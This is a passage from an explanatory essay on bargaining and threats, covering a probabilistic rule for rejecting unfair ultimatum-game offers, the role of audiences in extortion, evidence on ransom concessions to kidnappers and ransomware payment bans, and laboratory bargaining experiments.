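In the letters case, publication would cost the holder £100 and the victim £1,000, and the holder demands £300. If the fair outcome is that nobody pays, the victim should pay with a probability just below 100/400, or 1/4. If the fair outcome is instead an equal split of Cunningham's £1,100 surplus, the holder is entitled to £450, which is more than he demands, so the victim should always pay.

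A commenter on Yudkowsky's fiction raised a similar problem about a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each of whom can burn the silk if he and the merchant don't agree on a split. If half is a fair share for each highwayman, the merchant has an eighth of his silk left after meeting three. Another commenter replied that the merchant should let a highwayman burn it all rather than hand over half, or even 1%. This follows from the formula if the highwayman deserves nothing and loses nothing by burning the silk. The second commenter made an exception for a highwayman who has influence over other robbers along the next 20 miles and offers safe passage. That highwayman is providing a service, and the merchant has to work out what it is worth.

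The formula also can't always deter a speaker who would gain by acting anyway. The landowner who wants to divert a river would gain $300 by doing so, so *c* is −300. Suppose he demands $900 to leave the river where it is. If $650 is a fair payment, the victim should accept with a probability just below 350/600, or 58%. If she thinks the fair payment is nothing, he ends up $300 better off than she thinks he should be even if she always refuses, so no probability of acceptance will deter him. Samin accepts that the rule is not meant for people who are simply pursuing their own interests, such as a lender who repossesses a house.

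The forum post *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, from July 2026, asks whether the responder is making threats. By the textbook definition she is, even if she rejects unfair offers only some of the time. One commenter answered that if every possible refusal counts as a threat, a responder can only give in or threaten, so the word is no longer useful.

Another commenter thought that fairness has to come from outside game theory. In the commenter's example, Alice proposes to split some apples evenly, but Bob can double all his utilities and say that the apples matter twice as much to him. Nash's 1950 solution ignores the scale of each person's utilities, so the example doesn't quite prove the point. But Nash's solution also depends on what happens if the two don't agree, and in the button case people disagree about whether that should be the status quo or the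 outcome in which Alice presses her button.

### Firmer and greedier rules

A responder could instead accept $5 or more and reject everything else. This gives a proposer who knows her policy an equally good reason to offer $5. But as Yudkowsky points out, two such players would get nothing if one thought $5 was fair and the other thought $4.99 was. Another commenter suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. A proposer who offers *q* dollars can then expect to get (10 − *q*) × *q*/10 on average, which is largest when *q* is 5. This also encourages fair offers, but the responder rejects half of them.

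The table gives the chance that the responder accepts each offer and the amount she gets on average.

| Offer | Accept only $5 or more | Accept in proportion to the share | Accept just rarely enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100%, $5.00 | 50%, $2.50 | 100%, $5.00 |
| **$4** | 0%, $0 | 40%, $1.60 | 83%, $3.32 |
| **$3** | 0%, $0 | 30%, $0.90 | 71%, $2.13 |
| **$1** | 0%, $0 | 10%, $0.10 | 55%, $0.55 |

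The acceptance rates in the last column are almost the highest a responder can use without making low offers profitable. Even a proposer who tries to keep nearly everything succeeds about half the time, but he would still earn more on average by offering $5.

A responder who can publish her policy in advance could try to use it to get more than half. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about using the rule in practice, asked why she shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. Someone replied that this would fail even against a proposer who gave in completely. He would do best by offering her two-thirds of the money, which she would accept only 4/9 of the time, so she would average about $2.96.

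That policy is badly designed, but a responder could announce that she will reject anything under $9. The proposer can answer her with the same rule. According to Yudkowsky, he should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that she averages less than the $5 she would get by being fair. The rest of the time he offers less and she turns it down. This also answers the puzzle about the rock with "$9" painted on it. If an agent accepts the remaining $1 with a probability just below 5/9, a player who passes for a rock averages less than $5. Yudkowsky applies this only to robots that somebody designed. A farmer shouldn't turn down part of a harvest because the field has yielded an "unfair" amount of grain.

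### Honest disagreement

People who follow the rule still lose deals when they disagree in good faith about what is fair. Suppose the buyer thinks $14 is a fair price for the widget and the seller thinks $16 is. When she asks for $16, she stands to gain $6, but he thinks she should gain only $4. He accepts with a probability just below 4/6, so about a third of such sales fail. The seller gains about $4 on average and the buyer about $2.67.

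Armstrong suggested a better result in the discussion of Yudkowsky's earlier post, where each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. The buyer thinks the seller should gain $4, and the seller thinks the buyer should gain $4. Each would gain that much on average if they agreed to trade at $15 with 80% probability and otherwise walk away. They would then lose a fifth of their sales instead of a third. Neither could do better by misstating what they considered fair, because each player's statement affects only the other's payoff.

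Critics noticed that this also lets each player hurt the other without losing anything. The seller could threaten to announce that $19 was a fair price unless the buyer did her a favour, and she would lose no money by announcing it. Under Yudkowsky's version, she has a reason not to, because she gets less the more she skews her idea of fairness. Another commenter thought that very intelligent players who could read each other's decision procedures could reduce this penalty to almost zero, and would end up close to Armstrong's result.

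Small disagreements about fairness do little damage when there is only one thing to settle. If the buyer thinks $14.90 is fair and the seller thinks $15.10 is, only about 4% of sales fail. But if the parties disagreed this much over each of ten terms in a contract, and applied the rule to each term separately, about a third of contracts would fail. One critic of Samin's proposal worried that complicated negotiations could lose nearly as much as if nobody ever gave in, unless people changed their ideas of fairness after being turned down.

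In Yudkowsky's story, the children converge on a shared idea of fairness, so refusals become rarer. Samin thinks this makes sense for children who are learning how much effort different tasks take other people, but he doesn't think adults should do the same when bargaining with aliens, especially if it would move them towards an asymmetric split. If others know that an agent will revise its idea of fairness after enough failed deals, they have a reason to keep making unfair demands. But an agent that never revises its idea will keep losing deals if that idea was wrong.

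Agents can also reduce what they lose when bargaining fails, without settling what is fair. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two agents who bargain as they otherwise would but, if they fail to agree, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Center on Long-Term Risk also reports that agents who are sufficiently transparent to each other have strategies that guarantee each of them at least its least preferred trade outcome. If the only possible prices for the widget were $14 and $16, each party would be sure of gaining at least $4. However, a seller who loses less from a refusal has less reason to avoid one, so by the formula the buyer would have to accept a price of $16 less often.

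### Unequal effort

The fair split may not be equal. In a later lesson in Yudkowsky's story, two children have to solve a puzzle together to get the 12 jellychips, and one of them sometimes has to work much harder. The children propose that each of them rate their own effort and that they divide the chips in the same ratio. If one child rates her effort at 3 chips and the other rates his at 1, she gets 9 chips and he gets 3.

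A reader objected that this gives the wrong answer under the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what they add to the total over every order in which the players might join. Neither child can solve the puzzle alone, so they should share the net gain equally. The net gain is 12 chips minus 4 chips' worth of effort, or 8, so each should come out 4 ahead. The harder worker therefore gets 7 chips and the other gets 5.

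| Division | Harder worker | Other child | Gains after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In proportion to effort** | 9 | 3 | 6 and 2 |
| **Shapley value** | 7 | 5 | 4 and 4 |
| **Equal numbers of chips** | 6 | 6 | 3 and 5 |

If the harder worker proposes to keep 9, a partner who uses the Shapley value accepts with a probability just below 7/9, and a partner who ignores effort accepts with a probability just below 6/9. Both follow the acceptance rule correctly, but the second refuses about 50% more often.

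The Shapley value seems the best of these divisions when both children know how hard each has worked. When they don't, each has a reason to exaggerate, because under the Shapley value a child who claims an extra chip's worth of effort gets an extra half a chip. Splitting the chips equally prevents this, and it may be fair over the long run if the children take turns doing the harder job.

### Second offers and new information

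The formula assumes that a refusal ends the talks. In most haggling it doesn't, and one of Samin's readers showed how a proposer could exploit this. In the 12-chip game, the proposer starts by offering 1 chip and adds 1 after each refusal, up to 6. If the responder applies the rule separately to each offer, he ends up with about 10.3 chips on average instead of 6.

The reader suggested that after refusing one unfair offer, she should refuse any later unfair offers. Samin pointed out that this doesn't solve the problem. In the $10 game, a proposer can first propose keeping $9, which she accepts about half the time, and offer her a fair $5 if she refuses. He averages $7 and she averages $3.

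Samin recommends always refusing the first offer from someone who may come back with a better one, and explaining the rule to them. The responder then uses her probabilities only when a refusal would end the talks. She could also haggle as usual until the other side reaches its best offer, then apply her probabilities to that offer. Either method works if she can recognise a final offer, but proposers often call an offer final when it isn't.

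A more general remedy follows from Yudkowsky's earlier post, which says to count the other side's further opportunities when working out whether an unfair demand is profitable. Suppose the widget seller asks for $17 but can ask for $15 if the buyer refuses. The buyer has to keep the seller's average gain from both attempts below $5. If he accepts $17 half the time, she gains $3.50 from that attempt, and he can accept $15 afterwards only 60% of the time. If he accepts $17 nearly 5/7 of the time, he has to turn down $15 almost every time. If he never accepts $17, he can always accept $15.

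This stops the exploit, but it also rules out some honest second offers. A proposer might try his best alternative after the talks fail, find it worse than he expected, and come back with a better offer. Either side might also learn something new about what the goods are worth. If the responder has committed herself to refusing, they lose a trade that would benefit both, but without that commitment a proposer can pretend to have had bad news. The reader couldn't find a strategy that allowed for real news without also rewarding false news. The problem is milder when the responder can check the news, such as a fall in the market price.

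### Rolling the dice

The responder also has to refuse whenever the dice roll requires it. At that point she would still rather have $4 than nothing, so a responder who follows causal decision theory would ignore the dice and accept. The rule therefore requires the same ability to bind oneself, or to choose by policy, as refusing every time. It is also harder to verify, because a proposer who sees a responder accept $4 knows she has broken a promise never to accept it, but can't tell whether she has broken a promise to follow the dice.

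*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried to use the rule at work. Before a performance review, the employee told the boss that the chance of staying at the company would be 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The employee was rated average, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to fix the random number in advance in a way the boss could check later, but the boss thought this unnecessary.

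The employee ran a risk analysis team at a financial technology company, where people were used to probabilities. One commenter warned that in most other jobs, the same announcement would permanently damage trust and give the employee a reputation for playing nasty games. Another thought that publishing a probability rather than a fixed minimum might encourage an overconfident proposer to gamble on a low offer.

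The same commenter asked about a proposer who fixes his offer before he hears about the responder's policy. Samin answers that the responder should accept $4 with the same probability however the offer came about, because otherwise proposers would have a reason to commit early. If the proposer has reasoned the same way and committed himself regardless of her policy, as DiGiovanni argues he might, she can't deter him, but she loses less than she would by always refusing.

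### A rule without a derivation

Nobody has derived the rule from a formal decision theory. Yudkowsky offers it as an informal suggestion and says no plausible system has yielded a formal solution to the ultimatum game between two agents that choose policies. When Samin published his version, Wei Dai asked whether anyone could state the decision theory precisely enough to derive the results mathematically. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem about a year earlier.

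Yudkowsky argues informally that the rule makes a fair division stable. If other people think your fair share is $5, you can't gain by claiming it is more or less, and they can't gain by pretending it is less. This makes the division much like a focal point. But the argument works equally well for any division that people already expect. If everyone thought proposers should get $7, responders would accept $3 every time and would refuse at random only when a proposer asked for $8.

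*Cooperative Oracles* formalises Yudkowsky's earlier idea for games with any number of players. It takes as given each player's "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

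## What audiences, ransom payments and experiments show

So far, nobody has watched Alice and Bob bargain. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* (2020), Armstrong argues that onlookers make extortion much more powerful than hard bargaining, which he calls brinksmanship. An extortionist threatens to hurt you, while a brinksman threatens to wreck a deal you both want. Armstrong had already concluded that little separates the two except the default, but people who see the threats carried out react differently to each.

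Suppose Alice has a separate button for each of twenty people. She demands $1,000 from each, and pressing a button costs her $500. Everyone knows that Bob, one of the twenty, never pays. If he were her only target, she would gain nothing by pressing his button. With nineteen others watching, she profits if pressing it persuades just one of them to pay who would otherwise have refused. Armstrong thinks an extortionist might hope for one refusal, because punishing it could persuade all nineteen others to pay.

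Suppose a widget seller has twenty possible customers. If she walks away from a good offer because she wanted a better one, the other customers learn that she does this, and they make her fewer and worse offers. She has no reason to punish one buyer as a warning to the others, so a buyer who insists on a fair price has a good chance of getting it.

This is a problem for the reputation test, which assumed that extortionists leave known refusers alone. A racketeer might burn down the shop of someone who could never pay, to frighten the rest of the street. Since he would do the same to a rock's shop, his demand would count as a warning under the rock test. To avoid this, the test has to be whether the fire would benefit him if it changed neither the shopkeeper's behaviour nor anyone else's.

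### One or many on each side

The effect of an audience depends on how many parties can make threats and how many can receive them. Armstrong works through four cases.

| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| **One threatener** | Two superpowers in the Cold War: no clear best policy | A protection racket: extortion works, wrecking deals does not |
| **Many threateners** | A government and many possible hostage-takers: the target gains by refusing | Many extortionists and many victims: several patterns can be stable |

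Armstrong sees no real difference between extortion and brinksmanship in the superpowers' contest, because neither side could leave it or point to an agreed default. Even a lone target can be an audience for part of a threat, though. One reader pointed out that a blackmailer with several compromising photographs can release one to make the threat to release the rest credible.

A government that faces many possible hostage-takers has good reason to refuse their demands, even when refusing does great harm, because giving in would encourage the others. And if it is the only target, the hostage-takers have nobody else to frighten by carrying out their threats. Armstrong remarks that refusing to negotiate with terrorists seems to have worked well for governments. When there are many threateners and many targets, the threateners want to show that they will act and the targets want to show that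 they won't give in, and the result may depend on chance events in their history.

He expects brinksmanship to fail whenever there is an audience. A reader suggested that it might still work, because giving in to a hard bargainer is safer than paying an extortionist, so people should be more willing to do it. Someone who yields to a hard bargainer has signed a contract and can turn later bargainers away, while paying an extortionist attracts more extortionists.

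### A buyer nobody can avoid

Another reader brought up Walmart, which seemed to have profited from buying only from suppliers that offered cut-rate prices. On Armstrong's account, a reputation for doing this should have driven suppliers away. Armstrong answered that the case was closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible buyer has to sell to it or close, so a refusal to buy amounts to a threat to ruin the supplier.

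The discussion also produced a test for extortion. A proposal qualifies if the speaker would gain by making it even to someone certain to refuse, and then carrying out the threat at a loss to warn others. The reader objected that Walmart loses nothing by turning down one supplier if it can find another. The reply gave an example in which Walmart does lose. Checking a supplier costs Walmart $1, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. Walmart has already checked one that offers to sell for $10.50 and will go no lower. It refuses the offer and publicises the refusal. A replacement will cost at least $11, including the check, so Walmart has given up at least 50 cents to build a reputation.

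That reputation is useful only because the other suppliers can't sell elsewhere. In a market with several large buyers, they would avoid a buyer that had turned down $10.50. Armstrong's distinction therefore depends on whether people can avoid dealing with the speaker, not on whether the speaker proposes to do harm or to withhold a benefit. It also leaves the original widget sale unresolved, because that sale has one buyer, one seller and no audience.

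Onlookers may also disagree about what counts as wrecking a deal. Armstrong notes that if people have different ideas of fairness, a hard bargainer can get away with wrecking a few deals, as long as most onlookers don't think the demands are excessive. A buyer with unusually strict standards may lose trading partners in the same way.

### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

Kidnapping offers some evidence on whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers. The American and British governments say they make no concessions to terrorists who hold their citizens, while several other Western governments reportedly pay ransoms. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) used a statistical model to look for dates when the average rate of kidnappings changed. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the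 rest of the European Union, and ten countries known for making concessions. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) gives their figures for how often kidnappers obtained a concession.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| **American** | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| **British** | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| **Other European Union** | 18.8% | 21.1% |
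| **Ten countries known for concessions** | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group. For the whole period from 1978, the range is 26% to 57%. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler describes giving in as "trading one for one", because for each hostage a government gets back, kidnappers take roughly one more.

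Horner's article, a university press release, presents the 87% as a comparison between countries that negotiated and countries that didn't pay. According to Jenkins, it is an estimate of the increase that their governments' policies spared Americans and Britons. The researchers don't think refusal keeps anyone safe. Kidnappers took 84 Americans after 2001, more than any other nationality, and Sandler expects Americans to remain the main target whatever their government does.

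The table also shows that the groups differ less than their reputations suggest. Kidnappers got something in about one in ten American cases, and in fewer than one in four cases involving countries known for giving in. The study therefore compares two high rates of refusal, and doesn't show what would happen if a country always paid or never did.

### Why kidnappers may ignore the policy

Jenkins has studied hostage policy since 1972, initially for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. He accepts that refusal should deter kidnappers in theory, but says they may not know about the policy, believe it or care about it. One database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, 118 of them by unknown perpetrators. Jenkins thinks most of those perpetrators were criminals who wanted cash and didn't mind whether a government or a family paid.

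Kidnappers also have reason to doubt the policy. The United States has officially refused concessions since 1973, yet in the 1980s it secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. The US government also doesn't stop families and companies from paying, or other governments from making concessions on its behalf. And many kidnappers want something they can get even if the government refuses concessions, such as publicity, a human shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a captive and blame the government's stubbornness.

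Two studies that Jenkins reviews contradict Brandt and colleagues. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, found that nationality did not appear to influence whom jihadist groups kidnapped. Researchers at the think tank New America studied 1,185 Westerners taken hostage between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken.

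Nationality mattered much more once people were in captivity. Jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries, according to Loertscher and Milton. New America found that eight in ten European Union hostages held by such groups went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

These figures fit Armstrong's protection racket better than his case of a single government facing many hostage-takers. The Islamic State held captives from several countries at once, and Jenkins says terrorists may kill some hostages to put pressure on the governments of others. Citizens of a country that never pays are the obvious ones to kill. Jenkins warns that hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference. But Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists view France similarly yet release far more of its citizens,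 and the two researchers think ransoms are a plausible reason.

The disagreement about deterrence is harder to settle. Simple counts of hostages, such as New America's, don't show how many citizens of each country were living or travelling where kidnappers operated. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time. But their rates rose after 2006 for the European Union and after 2008 for the ten countries known for concessions. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans, so kidnappings of Europeans might have risen there even if no government had paid.

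Jenkins finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. Guerrillas in Brazil exchanged the American ambassador for 15 prisoners in September 1969, the German ambassador for 40 the following June and later the Swiss ambassador for 70. Argentina's government refused concessions, so guerrillas there began kidnapping company executives, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. One target's refusal can therefore increase the danger to others instead of protecting them.

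Paying doesn't always lead to more kidnappings either. American families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals at home, but few criminals attempt such kidnappings because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does.

### Bans on ransomware payments

A government that wants all its citizens to refuse together can make paying illegal. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments to kidnappers for a while, but Jenkins reports little apparent effect. Several governments are now trying the same with ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment.

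Britain announced the broadest of these plans on 3 December 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Schools, councils, hospitals and the operators of critical infrastructure would no longer be allowed to pay. The ban, planned for a National Security Bill, is not yet law. Other businesses could still pay, though medium and large ones would have to report attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, notes that ministers no longer mention an earlier plan to make these businesses notify officials before paying, which would have let the government block some payments.

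According to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025), the ban on ransom payments is meant to teach criminals that "the UK does not pay". For that to work, attackers would need to know which victims are banned from paying. Anyone can recognise a hospital, but the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies the ban covers. A government spokesperson did not respond when Martin's publication asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

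The Home Office also considered whether a partial ban would push criminals towards businesses that can still pay, as happened in Argentina. It judged the risk low because ransomware gangs mostly attack whoever they can. But this also weakens the case for the ban, because criminals who don't choose victims by their willingness to pay have no reason to spare a school that is banned from paying. Although the government already had a policy against using Treasury money for ransoms, the assessment's examples of recent victims include the British Library and a Scottish health board.

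In the United States, North Carolina, Florida and Tennessee already restrict ransom payments by public bodies (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024). StateScoop reports that North Carolina's law covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions. There is little evidence on whether these laws have reduced attacks. The Home Office warns that it may not be able to measure a fall in British payments, because so many victims never report them.

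### Fewer payments and more attacks

Victims have become much less willing to pay, even where paying is legal. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, found that 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025 (Paganini, 2025, *Ransomware payments hit record low*). In *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), Coveware says the rate reached another low in the second quarter of 2026. Only 15% paid when the attackers had stolen data without locking it.

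Attacks have not fallen as victims have become less likely to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects the gangs' total income for 2025 to reach about $900 million, close to the $892 million for 2024.

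Refusal may have deterred some attacks, because there might have been more if more victims had paid. But the refusal rate may have to be very high to make attacks unprofitable. Alice loses $500 each time she carries out her threat, so refusals by just over two-thirds of her targets would deter her. A gang that has already stolen a company's files can publish them for almost nothing. Coveware puts the median payment in the second quarter of 2026 at $150,000. If 15% of victims paid that much, a gang would collect an average of $22,500 per attack and would profit if each attack cost less than that. Under Samin's formula, a victim should almost never pay a threatener who loses so little by carrying out the threat.

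A few victims also have far more to lose than the rest. The average payment in that quarter rose by 176% to about $1.9 million, even though the median halved. Coveware attributes the rise mainly to a gang that stole sensitive records from law firms. The firms that paid were presumably worried about their own clients and not about encouraging further attacks.

Many victims who refuse to pay do so because they have learned that paying may not get them what they want, rather than to deter anyone. Advisers used to tell victims of LockBit, a large ransomware gang, that it would delete stolen data once they paid, because it needed to keep its promises to get paid in future. When police took over the gang's systems in February 2024, they found that it had kept data from victims who had paid. An audience gives extortionists a reason to carry out threats in public, but it can't make them keep promises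 that nobody can check.

### The same offer with different alternatives

Researchers can't easily use field data to separate the effects of a refusal policy from everything else that affects kidnappers and hackers, but in a laboratory they can change one feature of a bargain at a time. They have studied the ultimatum game most. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004). Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected less often when the offered share or the total sum was larger.

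So people refuse gains they could take, and most proposers offer enough to avoid this. But these results don't show whether responders object to the size of their share or to how the proposer treated them. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher separated the two in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). Their proposers had 10 points to divide and could choose between only two splits. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other varied.

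| Proposer's other option (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| **5–5** | 44% |
| **2–8** | 27% |
| **8–2, so no real choice** | 18% |
| **10–0** | 9% |

The responder's share and the result of refusing are the same in every row, so neither can explain the difference. Responders seem to have compared the offer with what the proposer could have done instead. An 8–2 offer looks greedy when the proposer could have split the money equally, but fairly kind when the alternative was to keep everything. Still, 18% rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, so intentions don't explain every rejection.

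This counts against the view that calling something extortion is just how rejecting an unfair split feels. Cunningham's arithmetic includes the fallback and the shares, but people also react to options that nobody took. Their baseline is closer to a moral one, based on what a decent proposer would have done with the choices available. An agent that only wants to deter low offers has less reason to consider intentions, but it should still treat a proposer who had no choice differently, because refusing can't change what that person offers.

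### A road with gates

In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested what happens when bargainers gain the power to harm each other. Two players each ran an imaginary trucking company and earned more the faster their truck reached its destination. The shortest route for both included a one-lane stretch of road, which they had to cross in opposite directions. Each also had a longer route, but they would lose money by taking it. The best plan was to take turns on the one-lane stretch.

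In one version, the players could only drive. In another, one player controlled a gate that could shut the other out of the short road. In a third, both had gates. The players couldn't talk to each other, and the money was imaginary.

| | Average joint result over 20 trips |
|---|---|
| **No gates** | $2.03 profit |
| **One player has a gate** | $4.06 loss |
| **Both have gates** | $8.75 loss |

When only one player had a gate, that player lost less than the other but still did worse than players in the version with no gates. This conflicts with the CoCo value's condition that an extra option never makes its owner worse off, though Kalai and Kalai didn't offer that condition as a prediction. The result also supports Diffractor's worry about rewarding people for acquiring buttons. Two ideal agents could have agreed on a price for leaving the gates open. These players couldn't negotiate one,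 and they might have been more careful if the stakes had been real.

### Threats that make themselves credible

*Credible Threats* reports a more recent experiment, in which 294 people played 20 rounds of a game with changing partners for real money. In a typical version, the first player could share, which gave that player $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If the first player grabbed, the second could accept $3 and leave the first with $17, or punish, which left both with nothing. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a message in advance.

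Letting second players send messages raised the rate of sharing from 41% to 58%. More than half of the messages contained a threat to punish. In the basic game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed instead of sharing, second players who had made a threat punished 43% of the time, compared with 18% of those who had sent another message. Standard theory treats such threats as not credible and predicts no punishment.

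The researchers attribute this to frustration. In their model, a player who gets less than she expected becomes angry, and the greater the gap, the more she will pay to hurt whoever caused it. If the second player expects $13 and the first player grabs, the most she can still get is $3. That is $10 less than she expected, so even a little anger is enough to make her punish the first player. If she had expected the grab, she would not be frustrated and would take the $3. When both players believe her threat, she expects more, so she is angrier if the threat fails and more likely to carry it out.

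Her expectation therefore serves as a baseline, closer to Nozick's statistical baseline than to his moral one. The players' reported beliefs fit this account. After a threat, both players thought sharing and punishment were more likely, and once the researchers controlled for the first player's beliefs and plans, the threat itself had no clear further effect on sharing. But the players chose whether to threaten, so those who did may already have been more willing to punish. The punishment rate after a grab was about 30% both across all sessions with messages and across all sessions without them.

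The experiment also gives some idea of whether people refuse often enough to deter. The table covers five versions of the basic game without messages. The last column is the punishment rate above which a first player who cares only about money would do better to share.

| First player's payoff from sharing | From an accepted grab | Left for the second player after a grab | Actual punishment rate | Rate needed to deter |
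|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$9** | $19 | $1 | 65% | 53% |
| **$8** | $18 | $2 | 48% | 56% |
| **$7** | $17 | $3 | 38% | 59% |
| **$6** | $16 | $4 | 23% | 63% |
| **$5** | $15 | $5 | 8% | 67% |

Second players punished often enough to make grabbing unprofitable only in the first version. They punished less when punishing cost them more, although deterrence required them to punish more. They may also have sympathised with the grabbers in the last version, where sharing would have left the first player with $5 and the second with $15. The first players responded roughly as one would expect, sharing 68% of the time in the first version and 8% in the last.

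An agent that applied Yudkowsky's rule, and thought sharing was the fair outcome, would punish at rates slightly above those in the last column. It wouldn't need to be angry, and it wouldn't refuse less often just because it lost more by refusing. Anger also has a weakness that a fixed policy lacks, because in the researchers' model, players who expect to be treated badly feel no frustration and accept whatever they get, so someone who has always grabbed can go on grabbing.
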